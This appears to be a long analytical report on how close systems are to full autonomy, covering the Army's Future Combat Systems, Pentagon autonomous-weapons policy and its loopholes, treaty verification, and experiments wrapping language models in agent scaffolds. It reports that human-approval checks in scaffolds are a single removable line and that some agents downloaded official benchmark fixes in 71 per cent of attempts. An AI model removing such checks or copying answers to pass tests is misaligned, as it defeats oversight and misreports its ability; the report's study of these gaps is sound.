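The National Research Council committee found no specific operational requirements for the ground robots. The Army had described how fast the robots should cross different kinds of terrain, but not how they should behave in combat. Officials had discussed giving the robots lethal missions, and some officials were worried about this.

The committee invented four hypothetical robots to assess. The Wingman would accompany a crewed vehicle and recommend targets, and a human would make the final decision on every attack. A Hunter-Killer team of at least ten vehicles could wait at an ambush site for 30 days, and a person at its base might have to approve the attack, depending on the rules of engagement. The committee stressed that these were illustrations and not proposed Army requirements, so they don't show what the Army intended.

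The program's papers treated different weapons differently. The 2004 white paper describes the armed robots' guns and missiles but does not specify who or what would decide to fire them. According to McHale, the technology would let one soldier control every aspect of the Armed Robotic Vehicle remotely, which suggests that a human would fire its weapons but does not establish a rule requiring it.

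The Intelligent Munitions System was a replacement for antivehicle landmines, and soldiers could switch it off to let friendly forces pass. The white paper placed it under the "positive control" of a command program. But RAND reports that a Pentagon review in May 2006 approved a test standard requiring the system to "autonomously engage targets with lethal effects munitions and achieve kills". Officials may have found this easier to accept because an ordinary landmine already explodes without anyone's approval. Even so, the standard shows that the program had no general policy of keeping a human in every decision to kill.

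Remote control was not a permanent limit either. The head of the Pentagon's joint robotics program, quoted in the 2002 study, said that "all users want autonomy ultimately", even if some could accept remote control at first.

The Army did postpone some of its weapons. It deferred both versions of the Armed Robotic Vehicle in 2003 because of their cost and restored them in July 2004. In 2006 it removed them again and sent them back to its research laboratories "for further technology maturation". It dropped the Intelligent Munitions System in January 2007, arguing that it could no longer afford the version it wanted and had no need for the one within its budget. These decisions were deliberate, but the recorded reasons were money and immature technology. Some officials were concerned about lethal robots, but the record does not connect their concern to any of the postponements and shows no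 other sign of a moral or safety objection.

### Why the parts did not become a brigade

When development began in 2003, only 7 of the 31 critical technologies had reached level 6. The Army had also halved the time for working out what it wanted. Its branches, such as artillery and aviation, wrote requirements for the best possible version of their own equipment, as they were used to doing. This left engineers too little room to make one vehicle slightly worse so that the whole brigade would work better.

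Some requirements were too loose because the people writing them did not understand the technology well enough to set minimum values. Engineers began designing equipment for requirements that were still changing in major ways more than two years later. Other requirements were too rigid. Officials found it hard to relax the weight limit because they had widely advertised the brigade's rapid deployment, even though analysts had doubted it.

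The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then undermined the program's central idea, which was that information would substitute for armour in any kind of war. RAND concludes that the fighting disproved this, because no intelligence the Army could obtain protected soldiers as well as armour did. The Army was slow to accept this, and its plan for how the brigade would fight hardly changed.

Joining the parts was harder still. FCS at times depended on more than a hundred other programs, and by 2009 its engineers had explored fewer than half of the required connections. For several years, the managers of the two radio programs barred their engineers from communicating with colleagues on FCS because they worried that reports of technical problems would spread.

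The network's radios would travel with the vehicles and pass messages to one another without fixed masts or cables. Scientists had not established how much information such a network could carry, and DARPA started a research program on the question only in 2006, three years after FCS entered development. GAO noted that the performance of these networks falls as they grow, and that tests had used only 30 radios or other connection points, while a brigade might need 5,000.

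Even single robots had trouble meeting their requirements. The smallest had to run for six hours between battery changes but could run for at most 5.4 hours in the best conditions. Designers found in December 2007 that the MULE was too heavy and took ten months to resolve the problem.

A program normally integrates its systems in the first half of development and uses the second half to show that they work. By early 2009 FCS had spent about 60 per cent of its development money but had not yet done most of the integration. The Army planned the first major test of the network for 2012, after settling the vehicle designs and only about a year before it was due to decide on production. By the time of that decision, Congress would have received requests for more than $50 billion in total.

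RAND thought that the Army's intentions were largely correct but that carrying them out involved far too many challenges. It also criticised the readiness scale, because a high score for a component does not show that the component will work with the others. The share of critical technologies at level 6 rose from less than a quarter in 2003 to about four fifths in 2009, but the forecasts for the whole system improved much less:

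| Date of forecast | What the Army expected | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | First fully equipped brigade by 2014 | About 10 years |
| April 2007 | Delivery of the core program in fiscal year 2015 | About 8 years |
| March 2009 | Key radio technologies meet FCS requirements in 2017 or 2018 | 8 to 9 years |

The milestones differ, but the brigade could not be complete until its radios worked, so more than four years of development had brought the finished system only a year or two closer. The last forecast also assumed extra money and complete success.

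### What survived cancellation

The Defense Department moved some of the equipment into a smaller program for infantry brigades. In 2010 GAO reported that the department had approved limited production of the first items while acknowledging that they were immature and unreliable. In a test that February, a missile launcher from the program had two hits and four misses, and the Army cancelled the launcher within months. Testers also recommended against fielding the ground sensors because the sensors had provided little useful information. According to DefenceTalk's *Army Ground Force Modernization Plans*, the department ended the infantry program early in production because of test results.

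iRobot's small robot did much better. Soldiers found it slow to use but said they would take it to war as it was, and in 2011 the Army approved sending 48 to a brigade in Afghanistan. In the same tests, it could not send pictures over the new network because its operators had difficulty connecting it. It was useful because soldiers could operate it without the rest of FCS.

The larger robots continued mainly as research. The Army cancelled the cargo and mine-clearing versions of the MULE in January 2010, though Lockheed Martin may have used what it had learned to build another cargo robot. The technology for the Armed Robotic Vehicle went to an Army research centre, where BAE Systems and General Dynamics continued working on it. One result was a 9.6-ton, six-wheeled vehicle that could carry the Autonomous Navigation System. In 2010 the Army was testing the vehicle's ability to drive itself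 at 50 miles an hour.

The Army continued the Autonomous Navigation System for about two years after FCS ended, then cancelled it in August 2011. General Dynamics lobbied officials to reconsider, arguing that soldiers still needed robots to deal with roadside bombs.

By October 2026 the Army again had driverless vehicles searching for targets, this time in the Fort Knox demonstration, but their driving software came from RACER, a separate DARPA program.

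### How far the lessons carry

FCS shows that a developer can have most of the components and still be far from finishing the system. In the earlier invented example, joining the ten components took three months. But when most of FCS's critical technologies had reached level 6, the Army was still eight or nine years from completing the system, partly because some of the remaining technologies connected everything else.

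A gap of that length would give most governments time to act. Lawmakers had years to debate autonomy, but the review they ordered in 2006 concentrated on whether FCS would work and what it would cost. The review was set for 2009 and was meant to decide whether the program should continue. GAO grouped the questions Congress wanted answered under technology, design, demonstrations and cost, with no heading for who could authorise a robot to fire. Congress had also encouraged the Army to use more robots. An iRobot executive told McHale that a 2001 defence law had set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

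Not every autonomous weapon may face the same delay, though. FCS tried to connect a whole brigade, while a single armed robot that chooses its own targets needs far fewer connections. The National Research Council committee scored how much different robots depended on each technology, from 0 to 5. Communications scored 5 for a remotely controlled vehicle but only 3 for an autonomous one that could work without the network. For the autonomous vehicle, perception for driving scored 5 instead of 2, and tactical skills scored 4 instead of 1.

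A robot working alone would therefore have depended less on the network, which was a major cause of FCS's delay. It would still have needed better navigation and target recognition, which were unfinished components. An army that had these but lacked a reliable network might even have had a reason to remove the human operator, just as jamming now gives Ukraine a reason to. The long delay in connecting the brigade's systems is weak evidence that the final step for a single robot would also take years.

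The evidence that surviving components shorten the next program's gap is more mixed. The iRobot machine reached soldiers after FCS ended, but it was based on the PackBot, which was already searching caves and disarming bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some of the navigation work was reused on another vehicle, but the Army then cancelled the system. Fifteen years passed between that cancellation and the Fort Knox demonstration. RACER's neural networks may depend much more on later progress in machine learning than on anything General Dynamics built for FCS.

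Outside research had always been important to FCS. DARPA, the Army and Carnegie Mellon University built Crusher, a six-wheeled robot for testing autonomous driving, while contractors were developing the FCS robots, and FCS managers hoped to borrow from it. Cancelling FCS removed the main customer for such work, but progress in the field continued. A developer who returned years later could find better driving software even if nobody had preserved the old code.

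The Fort Knox vehicles are also a much less ambitious project than FCS. They do not have to replace the Army's armoured vehicles or connect thousands of radios. To let them attack without approval, the Army would still have to make target recognition reliable enough to trust, but it would not have to finish the brigade it abandoned in 2009.

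## Weapons in which human approval is a software setting

Even if the Army trusted the target recognition, it would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, before letting the Fort Knox vehicles open fire by themselves. The first version dates from 2012, and the second is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### Where the Pentagon draws the line

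The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" without further human action, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A weapon is therefore classed as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what its owner intends it to do, so a robot with all the software it needs to choose its own targets could fit both definitions.

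The label matters because most autonomous weapons need a special review. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes need this review, as do ordinary weapons that engineers convert to autonomous ones. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if the military doesn't intend them to act autonomously in any mode, so an autonomous ability that engineers have built but nobody plans to use seems to escape the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need", when an army would most want to remove the operator.

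Neither version of the directive requires a human to approve each shot. Both require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, when the 2012 version was in force, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. It does not appear in the 2023 text either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Defense Department official cites the directive as maintaining that a human has always been in the loop.

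In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gubrud (2015) argued that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would not hold. A semi-autonomous weapon could have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection, and the Pentagon had not explained what selecting a target involved, a complaint he and Altmann had made before. His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous although it can search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among several and plan its final approach without contact with a human.

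Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz replied that what matters is whether a human has decided which targets to attack. They noted that homing weapons have long found their own way to such targets. One German torpedo of the Second World War, for example, followed the noise of a ship's propeller. If such weapons count as autonomous, they argued, the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that he was concerned about future weapons, and that a treaty could list older ones as exceptions.

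Scharre and Horowitz are right that ordering a missile to sink a particular ship is different from ordering it to sink any warship it finds. But the difference is in the order, and the same missile might be able to carry out either one.

The Pentagon's 2023 text settles some of this. It states that a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group", so an operator cannot select every tank of that model at once. Heather Roff had complained in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015) that the policy did not define "operator", so the term might mean the programmer who chose the training data. The 2023 text defines it as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which helps only a little. It also changes the definition of target selection from the "determination" that a target is to be attacked to its "identification"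 for attack, but neither word specifies what an operator must do at the controls.

Tan describes a case that the new text still leaves open. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets that a human selected.

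These definitions may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### What the switch would change

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann claimed that a semi-autonomous weapon could be made fully autonomous by "throwing a (software) switch" if it could already find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and run the attack once it received a "Go" signal. They thought a remotely controlled vehicle with only good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need new software for this. They also expected long trials, so their claim was only about how easy the conversion could be, not whether the converted weapon would be ready for war.

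The Navy engineer John Canning openly proposed such a switch in 2006, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. The military kept an operator "welded" to each armed robot to avoid killing someone by accident, and Canning thought this would make large numbers of robots too expensive and too slow. He suggested letting machines attack other machines on their own while humans decided whether to attack people. A "Dial-a-Level" control would switch each robot between the two modes.

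Turning Canning's dial would be easy, but building the sensors and software to recognise a rifle or rocket launcher and destroy it without killing the person holding it would be much harder. Canning listed these among the technologies that still needed development and thought no single sensor would be enough. If recognition is unreliable, the automatic setting is available but dangerous to use.

His legal precedents are weapons whose automation does work. Aegis, the American warship defence system, has had an automatic mode since 1973 that can run every step from detecting an attack to deciding whether to fire again. The Phalanx gun has defended ships automatically since 1980. The Patriot air defence system can also work with no human intervention, because its crew may have very little time to respond. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about a mile every second, so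 if the radar picks it up 50 miles away, the crew has less than a minute.

For these weapons the gap is only the time it takes to change modes. The directive exempts supervised defences of this kind from the special review if they protect ships, bases or vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles. The exemption makes sense for missiles, but the mode doesn't guarantee that the target is a missile. Breaking Defense noted in 2019 that the automated Aegis could shoot down aircraft with people on board.

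### Building the whole weapon first

In May 2019, Bruce Jette, the US Army's acquisition chief, described a tank turret that would find and shoot targets without human approval. That October he said that people who build such a system in little pieces and then try to assemble it will meet "1,000 interface problems" (Field 2019, *Top US Army official*). He thought it easier to reverse the usual order by building the whole system once and adding "breakpoints", where the machine must stop and wait for a human.

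The Army had learned from Future Combat Systems how hard it can be to join parts that different teams have built. In Jette's sequence, engineers integrate the system first and then add breakpoints for human approval. This avoids much of that difficulty, but it also removes most of the gap between having the components and having full autonomy, because an army that wanted full autonomy would only have to take the breakpoints out again.

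The week after the May talk, Army sources told Breaking Defense that the turret would use ATLAS, a system that detects possible targets, classifies them as hostile or not, and aims a 50mm cannon. ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger, so a person would have to fire. Jette added that engineers would install safety features and human controls before connecting the system to a weapon, even for a trial without ammunition.

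A missing trigger connection is a stronger barrier than a software restriction, because someone has to install a part to overcome it. But the part may be small, and critics said that the Army could easily modify ATLAS to bypass the human. Jette was interested in looser control. In one arrangement he described, the system would identify five targets, a human would approve all five at once, and the gun would attack them in sequence. This would require the automatic trigger that ATLAS lacked.

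The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that if a human authorises an attack on a whole group, the algorithm is making the recognition and firing decisions. He saw "a short journey" from there to fully autonomous tanks. It would be short if the Army had already installed the trigger for group approvals, because the remaining change would be to stop waiting for human approval.

### Drones in Ukraine

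Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a reason to automate more of a drone attack. With a guidance module, a pilot can select a target on the video feed and let the drone track it visually during the final approach, even if the radio link fails. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is still a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target.

How close such a drone is to full autonomy depends on what the module can recognise. Software that follows a marked patch of the image doesn't need to distinguish a tank from a tractor, so it could not choose a target by itself. Making that drone fully autonomous would require another component. A drone that also carries software to recognise tanks and suggest them to the pilot might need only a change of settings, yet the two drones could look identical from outside.

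In late 2024, Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* reported that autonomous drones in Ukraine could target people, although a human still directed them to do so. The Droid TW ground robot also recognises targets, but its operator does the firing. Target recognition is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, though neither example shows how often the machines would attack the wrong person.

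Undark also describes DroneHunter, a drone that catches other drones in a net and is in use in Ukraine. Its maker, the Utah company Fortem Technologies, began with radar that helped delivery drones avoid other aircraft. To build DroneHunter, its engineers reversed the goal from avoiding to chasing, which was nearly as simple as changing a plus sign to a minus sign. After a human authorises the hunt, DroneHunter flies, chases and captures its target on its own.

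Fortem still went through several generations of the aircraft and thousands of tests. The software had to learn to work in different conditions and to tell drones from birds. The company's co-founder said all of its customers wanted a human in the loop, so DroneHunter has stopped just short of full autonomy.

### Why a switch may not produce a usable weapon

The main reply to Gubrud and Altmann's warning is that a weapon with an autonomous setting may still be years from being useful. DroneHunter supports this reply, as does an older American program, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. This was a small cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield looking for tanks, missile launchers or people. By Gubrud's account, the program ended in 2005 amid concerns about the missile's reliability, controllability and legality. The missile was designed from the start to hunt on its own, but it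 never became a weapon that the military would use.

Testing can take a long time because serious mistakes should be rare. Suppose a commander will accept an autonomous robot only if it attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 engagements. If testers see no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the robot meets the standard once

(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

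That takes about 3,000 trials, or 300 days at a test range that can stage ten realistic engagements a day. A stricter standard takes proportionally longer.

But an army that already uses the robots with human approval can gather evidence much faster. If 100 robots each propose ten targets a day, their operators check 1,000 proposals a day.

| Acceptable rate of wrong attacks | Trials needed, with no mistakes | At 10 a day on a test range | At 1,000 a day in use |
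|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 days | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | More than 8 years | 30 days |

The last column is too optimistic. Tired operators may approve wrong targets without noticing, so some mistakes would be missing from the records. Results from open fields may not apply in a town, and an enemy that learns what the robots look for will change how it hides. Even so, using the weapon with a human in charge would shorten the testing that an army needs before it can remove the human.

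Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, praised Jette's turret because the Army would learn from it how the algorithms behaved and whether soldiers could trust them. The debate over which tasks to give the machine could then rest on "hard data and not supposition". That debate would probably be better informed, but it would take place after the Army had finished most of the work needed for full autonomy.

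Law and military caution can add further delay. American forces need a legal review for any new or modified weapon, and the directive requires more testing when a software change creates a new operating state, which would include a new autonomous mode. Commanders may also refuse to rely on a machine that could kill their own soldiers. These delays are real in peacetime, but a government can waive the special review, and a commander who is losing may accept a much higher error rate, such as one wrong attack in 100, which would take only a month of testing on the range.

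The air defence systems are the main evidence against the reply. Their automatic modes work because the armed services built and tested them for use, and because incoming missiles are easier to recognise than soldiers in a town. A country that tests an autonomous mode this thoroughly but leaves it switched off has almost nothing left to do before it can use it.

### What inspectors could check

Gubrud and Altmann thought that the easiest ban to verify would cover every armed vehicle without a crew. An inspector could see whether a vehicle had room for people. Such a ban would stop the strategy at an earlier component and leave a much longer gap. It would also prohibit the remotely controlled robots and drones that armies now depend on, so few armies would accept it.

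If remote control stays legal, inspectors have to distinguish remote-controlled weapons from autonomous ones that may be physically identical. Even if a government let them read the code, the army could install different code after they left. The Pentagon's safety rules make replacing the code easier. Before it fields an autonomous weapon, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An army could use the same feature to install new rules for choosing targets.

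Inspectors could check for a missing part, such as the trigger connection that ATLAS lacked, but an army could add the part after the visit. They could also look for large trials, which Gubrud and Altmann considered difficult to conceal. Satellites might well detect the trials, but a robot that fires after its operator presses a button looks the same from above as one that fires by itself. Outsiders would probably need a witness or leaked documents to tell them apart.

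The most detailed proposal is Gubrud and Altmann's glass box, which would work as follows:

1. The operator's console saves the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands and the command to fire. The country keeps this record.
2. The glass box on the console stores the time and a fingerprint of the record. Changing even one bit of the record later would produce a different fingerprint.
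3. The console sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors periodically collect the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the attack by themselves. If they suspect a violation, they ask the country for the full record and check that it matches.

If the weapon fired before the time on the command, or there was no command, the operator did not order the attack. The system would make records hard to falsify, and in ordinary cases it would not expose military secrets.

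It would work less well for the drones that Ukraine and Russia use most. A drone that explodes on its target destroys the second recorder. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has selected a target, the fingerprint may never reach the drone, so a missing fingerprint might mean either jamming or a violation. A government could also leave some weapons off the register. And a record of someone pressing "fire" 200 times in an hour would prove that a human gave the commands, but not that the human considered each one.

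Gubrud and Altmann thought inspections, technical safeguards and investigations together would be enough for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets. They expected strategically important weapons to require stronger measures.

Even the American public has trouble finding out how its own military applies the rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the special review. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a bill that would write the review into law, require weapons to record how they select targets, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The bill may not pass Congress, and it would rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose proposed budget for the year is two-thirds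 smaller. These records would help American officials, but other governments would have no right to see them.

### Two years to write the rules

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In 2023 the United Nations hoped to have a binding ban by 2026.

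Two years is far longer than the gap for a weapon with a tested automatic mode, and probably longer than the gap for a drone that already recognises its targets well. It may be shorter than the gap for a robot that still cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But the Geneva talks are preparation, not a response to a particular country taking the final step. They could shorten a later response if governments agree now on what counts as selecting a target, which records to keep and what to do about a violation.

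The preparation will help only if armies hold back until it is finished. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is due to review its directive every year, and jamming in Ukraine could make either side want autonomy at any time. If an army began the 300 days of trials in the example above on the day of the Geneva decision, it would finish in September 2027, 14 months before the experts' deadline.

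## Experiments on turning language models into agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file isn't deleted until other software, called a scaffold, runs the command. Adding a scaffold is the final step in turning a model into an agent. Researchers have done this with dozens of models and scored the results, so they can measure how much work the step takes and how much it improves performance.

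### What a scaffold does

Suppose a user wants an agent to fix a program that gets leap years wrong. The scaffold sends the model general instructions and a description of the bug. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the project's files. The scaffold finds the command in the reply, runs it and adds the output to the history. It then sends the whole history back, because the model retains nothing between calls. The next commands might open a file, change a line and run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the history too, and the model can try something else.

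In outline, the program looks like this:

```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat up to 250 times:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    command = find_command(reply)
    if command is "submit": stop
    if approval is required: wait for the user to agree
    result = run(command, time limit = 30 seconds)
    add result to history
```

Agents have different stopping rules. In MiniMax's *Mini-Agent*, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools. Most developers also limit the steps, time or money an agent can use.

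Mistakes usually don't end the run. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a scaffold that responds to a badly formatted reply or a command that takes too long by adding an error message to the history and continuing. Such a short program can work partly because its author doesn't have to foresee everything that could go wrong, as long as the model can read an error message and respond sensibly.

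Human approval takes up one line of the outline. In OpenHands, a larger scaffold, it is also a single branch just before the agent acts. The agent waits if the user has to confirm the action and otherwise goes ahead. Anyone who can edit the scaffold can remove the check.

### From Auto-GPT to a hundred lines

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT about two weeks later. Auto-GPT had the model break a user's goal into smaller tasks, and let it search the web and save files. By default it asked for permission before each action, but users could turn this off by switching to "continuous mode". It quickly became famous but worked poorly, often repeating itself or losing track of the goal.

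One programmer needed about two weeks to take the final step of turning the model into an agent. The agent worked poorly because the model was not yet good enough for the loop around it.

Later that year, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated what cheap improvements after a model's main training were worth. They reviewed published results on scaffolds, tools, better prompts, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. These techniques help with different tasks, so the researchers converted each improvement into a common unit:

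compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

A technique's gain is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the computing power used to train the model and *C*′ is what a developer would have needed to reach the improved score by training a larger model instead. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

A fivefold gain could undermine a limit on training compute. If regulators required a licence above 100 units of computing power, a developer could train a model with 40 units and then improve it until it matched a 200-unit model on some tasks. This is a numerical example of the overhang argument. But the estimates came from particular benchmarks, and a technique that gives a 20-fold gain on one task may do little for another.

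Programmers then built much more elaborate scaffolds, especially for writing software. The standard test was SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and checks its repair with hidden tests. In March 2024, according to the SWE-bench team's timeline, their scaffold SWE-agent solved 12.47 per cent of the tasks. SWE-agent had special commands for viewing and editing files, which its designers thought a model would need.

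In July 2025 the team released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only bash, an ordinary command line. It scored 65 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for fairness. This score and the earlier one come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of progress. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) puts the agent class, which contains the loop, at about 100 lines of code. Lieret and Jimenez explain that as models became more capable, much of the special equipment in SWE-agent turned out to be unnecessary.

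The 100 lines leave out the code that connects to models and runs the tests. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the agent at about 9,000 lines, presumably counting everything in the package. But OpenJarvis' *mini_swe_agent* ports the same agent in about 330 lines, so a usable version can be short.

Scores with mini-SWE-agent kept rising as the models changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved 52.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, solved 76.8 per cent in the run that Willison describes. The comparison is a little unfair because Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models. The SWE-bench team also warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold may not be comparable, because version 2 changed how the model issues commands. Neither problem is likely to account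 for all 24 points.

The benchmark is no longer a useful test of new models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent with mini-SWE-agent, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. The repairs are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training, and agents with web access can look them up. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let agents use the web, and those built on DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair in 71 per cent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

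### How much the choice of scaffold matters

If better models account for most of this progress, switching between decent scaffolds should change scores only a little. Several groups have tested this, and their results range from almost no difference to a loss of more than half the score.

Some of the smallest scaffold effects are in coding. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks from a newer benchmark that they had repaired. They tried each model in mini-SWE-agent and in Pi and OpenCode, two scaffolds with extra tools for reading, searching and editing files. The task explained 32 per cent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7 per cent and the scaffold 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task.

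Even the model's share looks tiny, because the calculation is about single attempts, which mostly succeed or fail for other reasons. The averages are easier to interpret:

| | Mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Average | 94.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 93.9% |

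At a success rate of 93.9 per cent, a single attempt has a variance of 0.939 × 0.061, or about 570 squared percentage points. The variance of the three scaffold averages is 1.6, which is 0.3 per cent of 570. The variance of the three model averages is 14.7, or 2.6 per cent, close to the published figure. A share of 0.3 per cent therefore corresponds to a range of three percentage points between the scaffolds, compared with more than eight between the models.

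Some of that three-point range could be luck. Liu and Han measured the effect of luck by running the same model in the same scaffold again. They used seven models and three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat run typically changed the result on 13 per cent of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13 per cent, while switching models changed 26 per cent.

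They did find real effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on a set of 445 tasks, probably because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a long reply hit the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but its scores in the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

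Scaffolds might matter more on longer tasks, where the agent has to keep track of its work for hours. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested this on 36 problems in AI research and development, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They ran each of three models in Claude Code, OpenCode and its own developer's scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's best result in three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, while its average result differed by up to 0.055. The choice of scaffold therefore affected a model's reliability more than its best performance.

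Other studies found much bigger differences. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant questions that can require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. He published his hypotheses in advance. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater.

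In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model. They cite a *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in SWE-agent but 34 per cent in a general-purpose scaffold, HAL Generalist. GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent respectively. In their own experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

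| Comparison | Tasks | Largest difference for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 36 AI research problems | 3.5 points (best of three attempts) |
| Dan and colleagues | 642 coding tasks | 7.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, own experiment | 100 coding tasks | 13 points |
| Liu and Han | 45 hard coding tasks | 14 points |
| Starace | 86 harder assistant questions | 28 points |
| Leaderboard data in Zhang and colleagues | A small set of coding tasks | 34 points for the two models above, nearly 48 for o4-mini |

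### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from including poor scaffolds. With mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI recorded 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69 per cent for GPT-5 on the full SWE-bench Verified, so a very simple scaffold can do at least as well as the better one on the leaderboard. The 34-point gaps show how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower scores, but they don't show that a good one is hard to build.

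Zhang and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem. Their weakest scaffold was likely to do badly because it had no retries and no way to recover from errors. They also chose models with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard, which kept the variance between models small. Even with the best scaffold, the three models scored only 60.5 to 65.5 per cent, whereas Vals AI got 76 to 78 per cent from the same models with mini-SWE-agent. The comparison is rough because the tasks and settings differed, but it suggests that the scaffolds limited the models' performance.

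A bad connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can have the same effect. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

The type of task also matters. A coding agent can search, edit and test with just a command line, but an assistant answering questions about the world also depends on how well it can search the web. Of Starace's three scaffolds, ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. Those two improved Opus's results by similar amounts, so the difference in tools may explain part of the 28 points. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, which might have made a scaffold that forces planning more useful than usual.

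The size of the effect also depends on which attempts are counted. The 28-point figure excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. If those attempts are counted as wrong answers, the gap for Opus is 14 points.

The range between the best and worst scaffold cannot shrink as researchers add more scaffolds, and a single bad one can make it very wide even if the good ones stay the same. An actor taking the final step would use the best scaffold it could get, so the gap test depends on how far the free scaffolds are behind the best.

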